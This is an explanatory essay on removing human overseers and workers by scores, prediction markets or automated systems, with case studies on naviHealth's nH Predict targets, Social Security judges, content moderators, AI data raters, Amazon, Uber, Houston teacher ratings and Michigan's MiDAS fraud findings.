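### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one and finds none sufficient: greater accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning behind the decision, and wider effects on society. He argues that machines will often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. He also argues that a human official will not necessarily treat someone with more dignity, since the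 official may rush through the case or dislike her.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

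Such a right would let an overseer demand evidence that her score was reliable before she lost the role over it. Many of the European airport's baggage screeners would have had grounds to complain, because they had seen too few planted images for their scores to be reliable.

Huq is also wary of individual appeals. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that people with money and know-how would appeal more often, and that human reviewers might overturn correct decisions. He prefers a compulsory audit or an ombudsman to examine the tool as a whole. An audit can improve how future overseers are scored, but it doesn't by itself reinstate someone removed under the old score.

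One of Huq's own examples shows that people can improve on a bad tool. Michigan's MiDAS software flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 percent of those accusations were false. When staff worked with the software, about 44 percent of the accusations were false, which Huq calls not much better than flipping a coin.

Huq writes mainly about decisions by the state. He considers machine decisions inappropriate if nobody has a sound measure of the outcome, and mentions that critics have made this complaint about software for evaluating teachers. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component. His argument fits baggage screeners much better than it fits many overseers. His limits would rule out automatic removal for raters who compare essays, and for a safety researcher who argues that a model is unfit for release, since she is partly making an ethical judgement.

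### Removal by prediction market

A company could use a prediction market to forecast what would happen if an overseer left, instead of scoring her past work. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. In 1996, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using one for chief executives. He wrote in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* that boards are meant to hold chief executives to account, but chief executives often nominate the board's members.

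His plan adds a separate market in the company's shares, where the exchange cancels all trades unless the chief executive leaves within a year. A buyer gets her money back if he stays, so she needs to consider only what the company would be worth if he left. Suppose the price in this market is $112, and the price in another market, where trades count only if he stays, is $100. Taken at face value, the two prices mean that the company would be worth 12 percent more without him.

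Hanson's original version used only the market on departure and compared its price with the ordinary share price. That comparison would give nearly the same answer here. If traders think he has a 10 percent chance of leaving, the ordinary price should be about 0.1 × 112 + 0.9 × 100, or $101.20.

Hanson wanted the gap to pressure the board, which would still make the decision. He later extended the idea into futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A company could make removal automatic by announcing that anyone loses their role once the gap passes, say, 5 percent. Such a price is a predicted metric and may have little to do with how well the person worked.

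Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded Hanson's guess that starting such markets for the Fortune 500 would cost about $1 million. According to FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, nobody has built them, partly because too few people would trade.

### When a price reflects news

Another obstacle is that a gap between two conditional prices need not show what a removal would cause. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this case in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025. Suppose a board is investigating its chief executive for fraud and will dismiss him only if he is guilty. Traders think guilt and innocence are equally likely, and expect the shares to be worth these amounts:

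| | Chief executive kept | Chief executive removed |
|---|---|---|
| He is innocent | $120 | $115 |
| He is guilty | $60 | $80 |
| Average | $90 | $97.50 |

The company would do better to remove him, given what traders know today. But traders also know that the board will keep him only if he is innocent, so they will pay $120 for a share in the market that counts if he stays and only $80 in the market that counts if he goes. The prices make keeping him look $40 a share better because they include what each decision would reveal about his innocence.

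Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. A is the better coin to flip. But if traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, B is the better bet, because if it turns out to always land tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

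A user of the prediction-market site Manifold set up this market and promised to reveal what B was a day before it closed. The price of B rose to about 90 percent, according to the Manifold newsletter article *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Replying in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices were badly biased, but attributed the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before anyone decides. He proposed letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision just before it happens. If the board doesn't know when it will decide, it can run a market before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

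In the fraud case, the board could publish its findings and then open the markets. If the chief executive is innocent, the prices will be $120 with him and $115 without him, so he stays. If he is guilty, they will be $60 with him and $80 without him, so he is removed.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example of a market that wrongly indicates a company should keep its chief executive, though he thinks such errors are rare. He suggests that organisations randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes they would otherwise accept. A company could keep a random one in twenty of the overseers its market had marked for removal, which would help traders estimate what happens when such people stay.

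Dynomight still maintains that no adjustment to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, and would treat conditional prices as one piece of evidence among others. Hanson's remedy works in the fraud case, but only because the board tells traders everything it knows. To do the same, a company deciding whether to remove a safety overseer might have to reveal what the overseer had found wrong with an unreleased model.

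### Few traders and cheap manipulation

Many investors have an opinion about Tesla's chief executive, but hardly anyone except a content moderator's colleagues and managers can judge her work. Traders also have to tie up money in a bet that the exchange may later cancel. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out, somebody who can earn 4 percent in a savings account may not bother to correct a clearly wrong price.

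If few people trade, a hostile manager can move the price himself by offering contracts in the "kept" market for far less than they are worth. If the price falls far enough to trigger the overseer's removal, the exchange cancels every trade in that market and refunds him in full. He can lose money only if she stays. Other traders could push the price back up by buying the cheap contracts, but a market on one moderator may not have any other traders. Hanson doesn't think manipulation is a serious problem for prediction markets in general. The Manifold newsletter disagrees, citing a study carried out on the site.

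*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines markets that accept or reject proposals based on their expected effect on a digital asset's price. It describes how proposers can raise the conditional price without creating matching value, and concludes that a robust version of such a market can't yet run without human gatekeepers. A company that adopted a market to avoid human review might therefore still need people to review the market.

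### A safety overseer who delays a release

An AI forecaster could replace the missing traders. In September 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells such forecasts, used one to predict what would happen if eight companies kept or replaced their chief executives. Each run took about twenty minutes and cost about $30. For Tesla, the median forecast of annual earnings per share in 2029 was $2.35 if Elon Musk stayed and $2.33 if the board replaced him. But the forecast share price was $430 if he stayed and $320 if he didn't. The earnings forecasts give almost no reason to prefer either choice, while the share price forecasts give a strong reason to keep him. The forecasts can't be checked until 2029, and even then only those for the decision actually made can be.

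The choice of outcome matters even more for a safety overseer. Suppose one objects to releasing a profitable AI model. Removing her would speed up the release and add $6 to the value of each share. It would also raise the chance of a serious incident from 4 to 9 percent, and an incident would cost shareholders $40 a share. The extra risk costs them 5 percent of $40, or $2 a share, so traders price the shares at $104 if she is removed and $100 if she stays.

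The overseer loses her job if the decision follows a market on the share price but keeps it if the decision follows a market on the chance of an incident, even though the traders in both markets have the same beliefs.

The company could try to combine the two outcomes. If an incident also did H dollars of harm to outsiders for every share, removing her would do more harm than good overall once

0.05·H > 4, which means H > 80.

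Traders in the company's shares have no reason to estimate H, so somebody else would have to. An incident market doesn't need that estimate, but it is hard to learn from. Even if the company removed the overseer, there would be a 91 percent chance of no incident, and executives could then cite the lack of one as proof that she had been too cautious.

Under futarchy, voters would choose the outcome that the market forecasts. In a company, the board or the executives would probably choose it. If the choice were left to the executives who want the release, they could pick the share price and truthfully say that none of them had decided to remove the overseer.

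## Oversight staff whose jobs depended on a score

At the American company naviHealth, a software forecast has already counted against the staff who were supposed to check it. The company, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. Case managers, mostly nurses and therapists, follow the patient's recovery and can press for more time.

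In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth graded case managers on how closely their patients' stays matched the estimates. Their series, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

### A target of one percent

In 2022 naviHealth wanted each case manager's patients to stay within 3 percent of the number of days its software predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to the combined days of all of a case manager's patients, so if the software allotted 100 days to ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total.

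A case manager could offset one patient's long stay with another's short one, but 1 percent leaves little room. Suppose she has 27 patients, as one case manager interviewed by STAT did, and the software predicts a 17-day stay for each. One percent of their combined 459 days is less than five days. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient who the software predicted would leave after 13.2 days, although doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16. Sixteen extra days for one patient would put the case manager about 3.5 percent over.

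The 2023 target also counted patients who left early because they had to go back to hospital. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days relapses and leaves on day 3, the total falls by 14 days and her case manager's score improves.

Luck matters too. Suppose a case manager handles 500 patients a year. The software predicts 17 days for each and is right on average, but individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 8 days. If the stays are independent of each other, the standard deviation of her yearly total is

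8·√500 / (500·17) ≈ 2.1 percent.

Even if she has no influence on how long her patients stay, she will exceed a 3 percent target about 8 percent of the time and a 1 percent target about 32 percent of the time. If her patients are slightly sicker than the software accounts for and each need one extra day, she will exceed the 1 percent target about 99 percent of the time.

### What happened to case managers who missed it

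Former employees told STAT they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload.

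Lynch's removal wasn't automatic. The company had put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve, so people had looked at her record before she lost her job. But if the former employees are right, those people did not ask whether her patients had needed the days.

naviHealth disputes this. A spokesperson said that the 1 percent target used company-wide data and was one of several measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that they did not use it in isolation to judge an employee. The documents fit the claim about several measures, since a staff presentation also tracked how many patients people managed and how many they met in person. They fit the claim about company-wide data less well. The target appeared in an individual case manager's goals for 2023, and the presentation broke down results against it month by month.

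The evidence that the target existed is therefore strong, but the evidence of how many people lost their jobs over it is much weaker. STAT's main article on the target relied on three former case managers, two of them anonymous, and Lynch is the only one it names as dismissed.

### How the work changed

naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. When one of Lynch's patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, still couldn't climb the stairs in his home, her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them sitting. She felt terrible asking, though she also thought that Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay.

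Supervisors also counted how many of each case manager's patients appealed a denial. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. The company said it asked about reasons to improve its service. Whatever the motive, a count like this makes an appeal look like the case manager's failure, even when the patient is right.

The case managers in the presentation met the target early in 2023 but, despite the pressure, drifted above it in the summer. Some former staff liked the software and thought it gave a useful picture of what a patient would need, but they objected to how managers applied it.

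UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators (the company's name for case managers) may approve care but may not deny it. According to the memorandum, about 122 physicians, called medical directors, decide every denial after reviewing the patient's own records. On this account, each coordinator has real power because she can keep a patient in care without asking a doctor.

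The former staff, however, said they had to ask for extensions and that the doctors refused most of them. In 2021 employees complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations, and their supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document. But even a doctor who reads everything depends on the case manager to explain why a patient needs longer than most, and the target gave case managers a reason not to.

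### The lawsuits

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A month later, patients sued Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers and is not used to decide coverage. Humana says that only physicians deny care.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the UnitedHealth families pursue two claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions.

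The case may yet reveal how many people lost their jobs because of the target. A magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such stays (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). She refused to order the disciplinary records of all naviHealth staff. Herman (2026) reported that the company had until March 30 to comply.

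The magistrate judge's order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but it doesn't show how much either the software or the scoring contributed, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time and the 3 percent target is documented only from 2022. The judge left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

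The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may be postponed. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that, at a hearing in September, the magistrate judge extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest.

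More of the claims in the Humana case have survived. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the patients may pursue claims of fraud and unjust enrichment as well as breach of contract and breach of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Scheduling Order* (2026) sets an October 2026 deadline for their request to represent other patients and allows written arguments about it until April 2027.

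### Where the 90 percent error rate comes from

The 90 percent figure in headlines such as Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients challenged were reversed. In *Class Action Complaint*, the suit against Humana, Barrows and Hagood (2023) make the same allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that plaintiffs believe but have not yet proved.

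They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but their source is a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that across Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of refusals to authorise care in advance, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

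Neither reversal rate reveals how many denials were wrong overall. Call the share of denials that people appeal a, the share of appealed denials that were wrong r, and the share of unappealed denials that were wrong u. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

a·r + (1 − a)·u.

Nobody reviewed the denials that were not appealed, so nobody knows what share of them were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be almost anything.

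| | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As alleged in the lawsuits | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The true figure might be below 90 percent because families with a strong case are more likely to appeal. But some patients with a strong case are too ill or confused to appeal, so the unappealed denials could be wrong too.

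Counting reversals also has problems. Gloria Bent told STAT that she won two appeals over her husband's nursing-home stay but lost the third, and he had to leave. An appeal may also succeed because the nursing home sends in records that the insurer hadn't seen.

None of this measures the error of nH Predict itself. That would require comparing its predictions with how long patients actually needed care, including the many who went home on time and never received a denial. naviHealth couldn't point STAT to any peer-reviewed study that had done so, even though it was holding its case managers to within 1 percent of the forecast.

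### Social Security judges with high approval rates

Decades before nH Predict, American officials tried to use a number to correct human decision-makers. Social Security's administrative law judges hear appeals from people whose disability claims the agency has denied. They review officials' decisions rather than an AI's, but they too can cost their employer money by disagreeing with it.

In 1980 Congress passed the Bellmon Amendment, which required the agency to review its judges' decisions on its own initiative. From 1981 the agency aimed this review at judges who awarded benefits in an unusually large share of their cases. Its Appeals Council could overturn the awards. Judges who didn't improve could expect counselling, and the agency did not rule out stronger measures.

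A judge's allowance rate, the share of claims the judge approves, doesn't show whether the decisions are right, because reviewers can disagree widely about which claims to approve. In a study the agency sent to Congress in 1982, judges had approved 64 percent of a sample of about 3,600 claims. The Appeals Council's staff would have approved 48 percent of the same claims. Another office, which applied the stricter standards of the officials who make the first decisions, would have approved 13 percent.

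The review was also one-sided. It could catch judges who wrongly awarded benefits, but judges who wrongly refused them would have low allowance rates and attract no special attention. A judge could most easily escape the review by refusing more of the doubtful claims.

The judges' association sued, and the agency said it was trying to improve the quality of decisions. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), federal district judge Joyce Hens Green found that the agency's focus on allowance rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". She concluded that judges could reasonably have felt pressure to approve fewer claims, and that the programme violated the spirit of the law protecting their independence. She ordered no remedy because the agency had by then stopped singling out individual judges. Her ruling doesn't establish how many claimants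 lost benefits because of the pressure.

### A judge who decided half as many cases

To dismiss a judge, the agency had to prove good cause at a hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate federal body that decides civil-service cases. Someone outside the organisation that set the target could therefore block a judge's dismissal, a protection that naviHealth's case managers lacked.

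In *Social Security Administration v. Goodman* (1984), the agency wanted to remove Judge Goodman because he completed only about half as many cases as the average judge. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that low output could justify removing a judge, but found that the agency hadn't shown that his cases were comparable with other judges'. A judge whose claimants have thick medical files and no lawyer may finish fewer cases while working just as hard.

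In *Shapiro v. Social Security Administration* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the removal of a judge for low output and rejected the argument that *Goodman* rules out comparisons with colleagues. The agency can use such comparisons if it can justify them.

The Social Security Administration has continued to set numerical goals. In 2007 its chief judge asked each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. The judges' union sued in 2013, arguing that this goal pushed its members to approve too many claims. An award is quicker to write than a refusal, and a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal. The earlier Bellmon reviews had pushed judges toward approving too few claims.

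A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2015, which left the goal in place. The court held that the judges had to take such complaints through civil-service procedures.

A dishonest judge can also score well on a count of decisions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2011 that David Daugherty, a judge in West Virginia, had decided 1,284 cases in the previous fiscal year and awarded benefits in all but four. His total was nearly twice the top of the agency's range. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from a lawyer whose clients he had approved.

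Administrative law judges may lose the hearing before the Board. In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it considered the layers of protection against removing these judges unconstitutional and would stop defending those protections in court. If the courts agree, the agency might no longer have to prove that a judge's case count is a meaningful measure of his work before removing him.

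### Content moderators and their auditors

Content moderators can lose their jobs over a low accuracy score without a hearing. In 2019 Casey Newton of *The Verge* described a site in Phoenix where the contractor Cognizant moderated posts for Facebook. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and each disagreement lowered the moderator's score. The target was 95 percent, and moderators told Newton they could be fired for a few mistakes in a week.

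People did both the grading and the firing, so this was not automatic removal either. Moderators could ask an auditor to change a mark, and some pressed hard. One auditor said moderators had confronted him outside work over their scores. Moderators who press for a higher mark put effort into persuading the auditor, and if they succeed, their scores rise even though they made no better decisions about posts.

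In response, Facebook promised to audit its contractors more regularly, including through unannounced visits. These audits could improve working conditions, but they wouldn't show whether the auditors' verdicts were right.

### Raters who lose access to work

Companies that commission ratings often filter workers with trial tasks before the job and checks on their results afterward, as *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) describes. The paper argues that these companies tend to notice the people behind the data only when something has gone wrong, and then treat them as bad actors.

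The best evidence on what happens to American raters is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity. It is based on a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The report states that the vendors who employ raters often have automated systems that flag people who miss certain targets and may suspend them until they pass another test.

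Of the workers surveyed, 31 percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. The 31 percent is not a reliable rate for the industry because the organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with a grievance. The figure also covers suspensions for any reason, so it doesn't show how many people lost access over a score.

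In interviews, a rater at Telus said that the company graded workers every week with quality-control tasks but didn't train them for the more complicated ones. A rater at GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google's projects, said that the company expected 97 percent accuracy but gave raters guidance that didn't cover the range of answers they had to rate. Only 14 percent of those surveyed thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing.

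Raters can also lose marks for being right. A former worker on the platform Outlier with expertise in business said that someone without it had marked their answers down. Managers often advised raters to raise their average by doing more good work rather than appeal. Suppose one wrong mark in 20 tasks leaves a rater on 95 percent. To reach 97 percent, she needs 14 more tasks in a row without a bad mark. This restores her score, but the reviewer's mistake stays in the data, and the reviewer never hears about it.

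Time limits tend to have the same effect. More than half of the workers who had a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus rater described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for time beyond the five minutes. A rater would have to work unpaid to watch a long video in full, and might miss a violation by watching only part of it.

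### An account closed for three months

One report in the survey describes something close to automatic removal. A former Outlier worker logged in to find a notice of suspension for violating community guidelines. The worker wrote to the support team and received what looked like a template reply that didn't address the case. The worker had no formal way to appeal. After three unpaid months, a manager the worker had contacted privately got the account reopened.

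The worker concluded that software had flagged the account and that nobody had looked at it until the manager did. That is plausible, but it is the suspended worker's inference, and the notice cited the guidelines rather than a quality score. The worker did get human review from the manager, but only by having a friendly manager to write to.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task platform MTurk, complained that workers never learn what led to a suspension. She said the platform's reason is that explanations would help scammers. That concern is valid, since a cheat who knows which pattern got him caught can avoid it next time. But an honest worker needs the same information to show that the platform made a mistake.

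### Fired for using AI to train AI

OpenAI's contractors face the same secrecy. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors who work on the company's models. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work.

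People did at least part of the detection. The instructions forbid reviewers to use AI, or software that claims to detect AI-written text, because such detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, overused dashes and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Contractors also post doubtful examples in group chats and ask each other whether AI wrote them.

Who makes the final decision is less clear. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models on projects, that it invests heavily in "tools and systems to detect misuse", and that it removes people immediately once it has confirmed that they used AI. The word "confirmed" suggests that someone checks before a dismissal, but Mercor did not say who checks or what they examine. The instructions to reviewers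 don't rule out that Mercor uses its own software. On the available evidence, these dismissals followed human suspicion and probably human confirmation, with no sign that a score triggered them.

Some checks are clearly necessary. One contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" before receiving a letter about the "authenticity" of the work. Another, who has trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Seeded test cases with clear answers would probably expose the second contractor quickly, but they wouldn't catch someone who lets a good AI model answer them.

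Human reviewers can still remove many innocent people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80 percent of them but wrongly accuse 2 percent of the rest. They will accuse 400 people who used AI and 190 who didn't, so almost a third of the accused will be innocent. A second review of each case could clear many of the 190 if it used evidence beyond the style of the text, such as a record of how the contractor wrote it.

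Accused contractors can do little to defend themselves because the instructions tell reviewers not to reveal why they suspect someone. Revealing the reasons would make AI use easier to hide. But a contractor who wrote every word herself, and who works fast and often uses dashes, would not know what she had to disprove.

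## Automated dismissals and benefits decisions without effective review

The OpenAI contractors lost their jobs after other people had judged their work. Warehouse workers, drivers, teachers and benefit claimants have lost jobs or money when software made more of the decision and the human check was missing, weak or disputed. The employers have published almost nothing about how many of these decisions were wrong. There is much better evidence from Michigan and Australia, where governments had to reopen their decisions in bulk.

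### Amazon's warnings and dismissals

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a warehouse worker who had complained of his dismissal. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, quotes the lawyer as writing that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse, roughly a tenth of the staff there, for inefficiency in about a year, according to CBS News.

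The system issued a warning when a worker missed a productivity target or left their station without explanation. Managers asked about absences every day and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. The lawyer wrote that the system fired workers after several warnings.

Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports a fuller denial, in which the company said that no automatic system dismissed anyone, that its outside lawyer had been mistaken, and that it was correcting the record with the Board.

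The lawyer had good reason to describe her client's system accurately to a federal agency, but also a reason to stress the automation, since a manager can't have dismissed a worker out of spite if software made the decision. Her letter and Amazon's denial leave it unclear whether anyone had to approve a dismissal. Managers may have been able to stop warnings under either account, but a manager who asks why someone left their station is judging the excuse, not whether the target was reasonable.

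There is no public count of how many of the 300 workers Amazon should have kept. The system became public through one worker's complaint and a leaked letter, about twenty months after the start of the period the letter described. One manager spending an hour on each dismissal could have reviewed all 300 in only seven and a half working weeks.

### Uber's fraud team in Kraków

Uber's software checks drivers for signs of fraud, such as irregular trips or programs that manipulate the driver app. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the company dismissed several drivers over such signs, gave them no further explanation and refused them an appeal. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate them. Uber had not defended the case, so the court did not test its version of events.

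A month earlier, the same court had ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about the data behind its suspensions and wage penalties, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021).

In the cases that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber argued that its decisions weren't fully automated because a risk team in Kraków investigated every signal of possible fraud by hand. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court rejected it in April 2023, as Turner (2023) recounts in a summary of the three linked Uber and Ola judgments. The appeal court held that Uber hadn't shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

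Uber claimed that people investigated each case, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, the court had no examples or figures for drivers whose cases the team had decided after blocking their accounts and then talking to them. If Uber had shown that the team reinstated one blocked driver in ten after a phone call, the court could hardly have called the review symbolic. When a team never reinstates anyone, the software may be excellent, or the team may be approving all of its recommendations.

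The appeal court's ruling was about what information the drivers could demand, so it doesn't establish whether any of them had committed fraud or how many deactivations were mistaken. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets entitled them to withhold information needed to explain a decision. Six months later, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found that Uber had still not complied.

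### Houston teachers and a formula nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a form of predicted metric. A software company, SAS, calculated how much the test scores of a teacher's pupils had grown and compared this with the growth it expected, based on the statewide average. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the system in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). SAS turned each result into an index:

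index = teacher's score / standard error of that score.

The standard error shows how far a score typically varies by chance. The district rated teachers ineffective if their index was −2 or lower. If chance errors follow a normal curve, an exactly average teacher has a 2.3 percent risk of scoring that low in any one year.

People made the dismissal decisions, but they had reasons not to question the scores. In 2012 the district added low scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract. It aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals on progress towards that goal. A principal who defended a low-scoring teacher could hurt his own evaluation. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to make their classroom ratings match the scores, which would have made those ratings useless as independent evidence. The district denied this,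 and the judge found the evidence inconclusive.

Most low scorers nevertheless stayed. The share who left rose from 20 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the third.

Texas law entitled a teacher facing dismissal to a hearing, where she could bring a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But she couldn't check her score, because SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district. The district never audited the results. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It told teachers that to do so it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too.

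The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers whose employer had fired them for drug use after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had overturned the firings because the controllers could not arrange their own tests of the samples. In May 2017 Smith ruled that the teachers likewise had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and he let their claim of unfair procedure go ahead.

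He rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly for their use to be rational, because he held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. His ruling protected a teacher's chance to find a calculation error, but not her interest in a formula that measures good teaching. According to Education Week (2017), the plaintiffs had also argued that the formula put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores.

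The district settled the case in October 2017, before a final judgment and after it had stopped using the scores. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such measures, set up a panel to discuss teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

Nobody knows how many of the scores were wrong. The local union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had sought to end between 2012 and 2014 because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings, so their scores were never examined at a hearing.

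### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system, which Huq uses as an example of a bad tool, made tens of thousands of fraud findings against unemployment claimants between October 2013 and August 2015. As the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records and sent a questionnaire if the two differed. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud. The software had no means of judging intent, and it also found fraud if a claimant picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she indicated she hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

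Penalties were as high as four times the overpayment. One woman received a bill for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. If claimants didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Many of the discrepancies came from the way MiDAS treated income. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a quarter's earnings evenly over every week. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other nine weeks. MiDAS assigns her $400 a week throughout, so all nine of her reports look false.

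Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised Michigan to have an examiner review each decision that the software recommended, but the state left this step out. The review would still have made overrides harder than approvals, because an examiner could have agreed with the software on her own authority but would have needed a manager's approval to disagree. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

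It is not always clear whether a person took part in a decision. In one lawsuit, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against a claimant. But the status changes in the file had the label "batch", which means automatic processing, and had happened within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Huq's figures of 85 percent for software alone and 44 percent with staff involved are the reversal rates reported in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The second rate covers 22,589 findings that had also gone to an investigator. The gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random. They may have received cases that already had stronger evidence of fraud.

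A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

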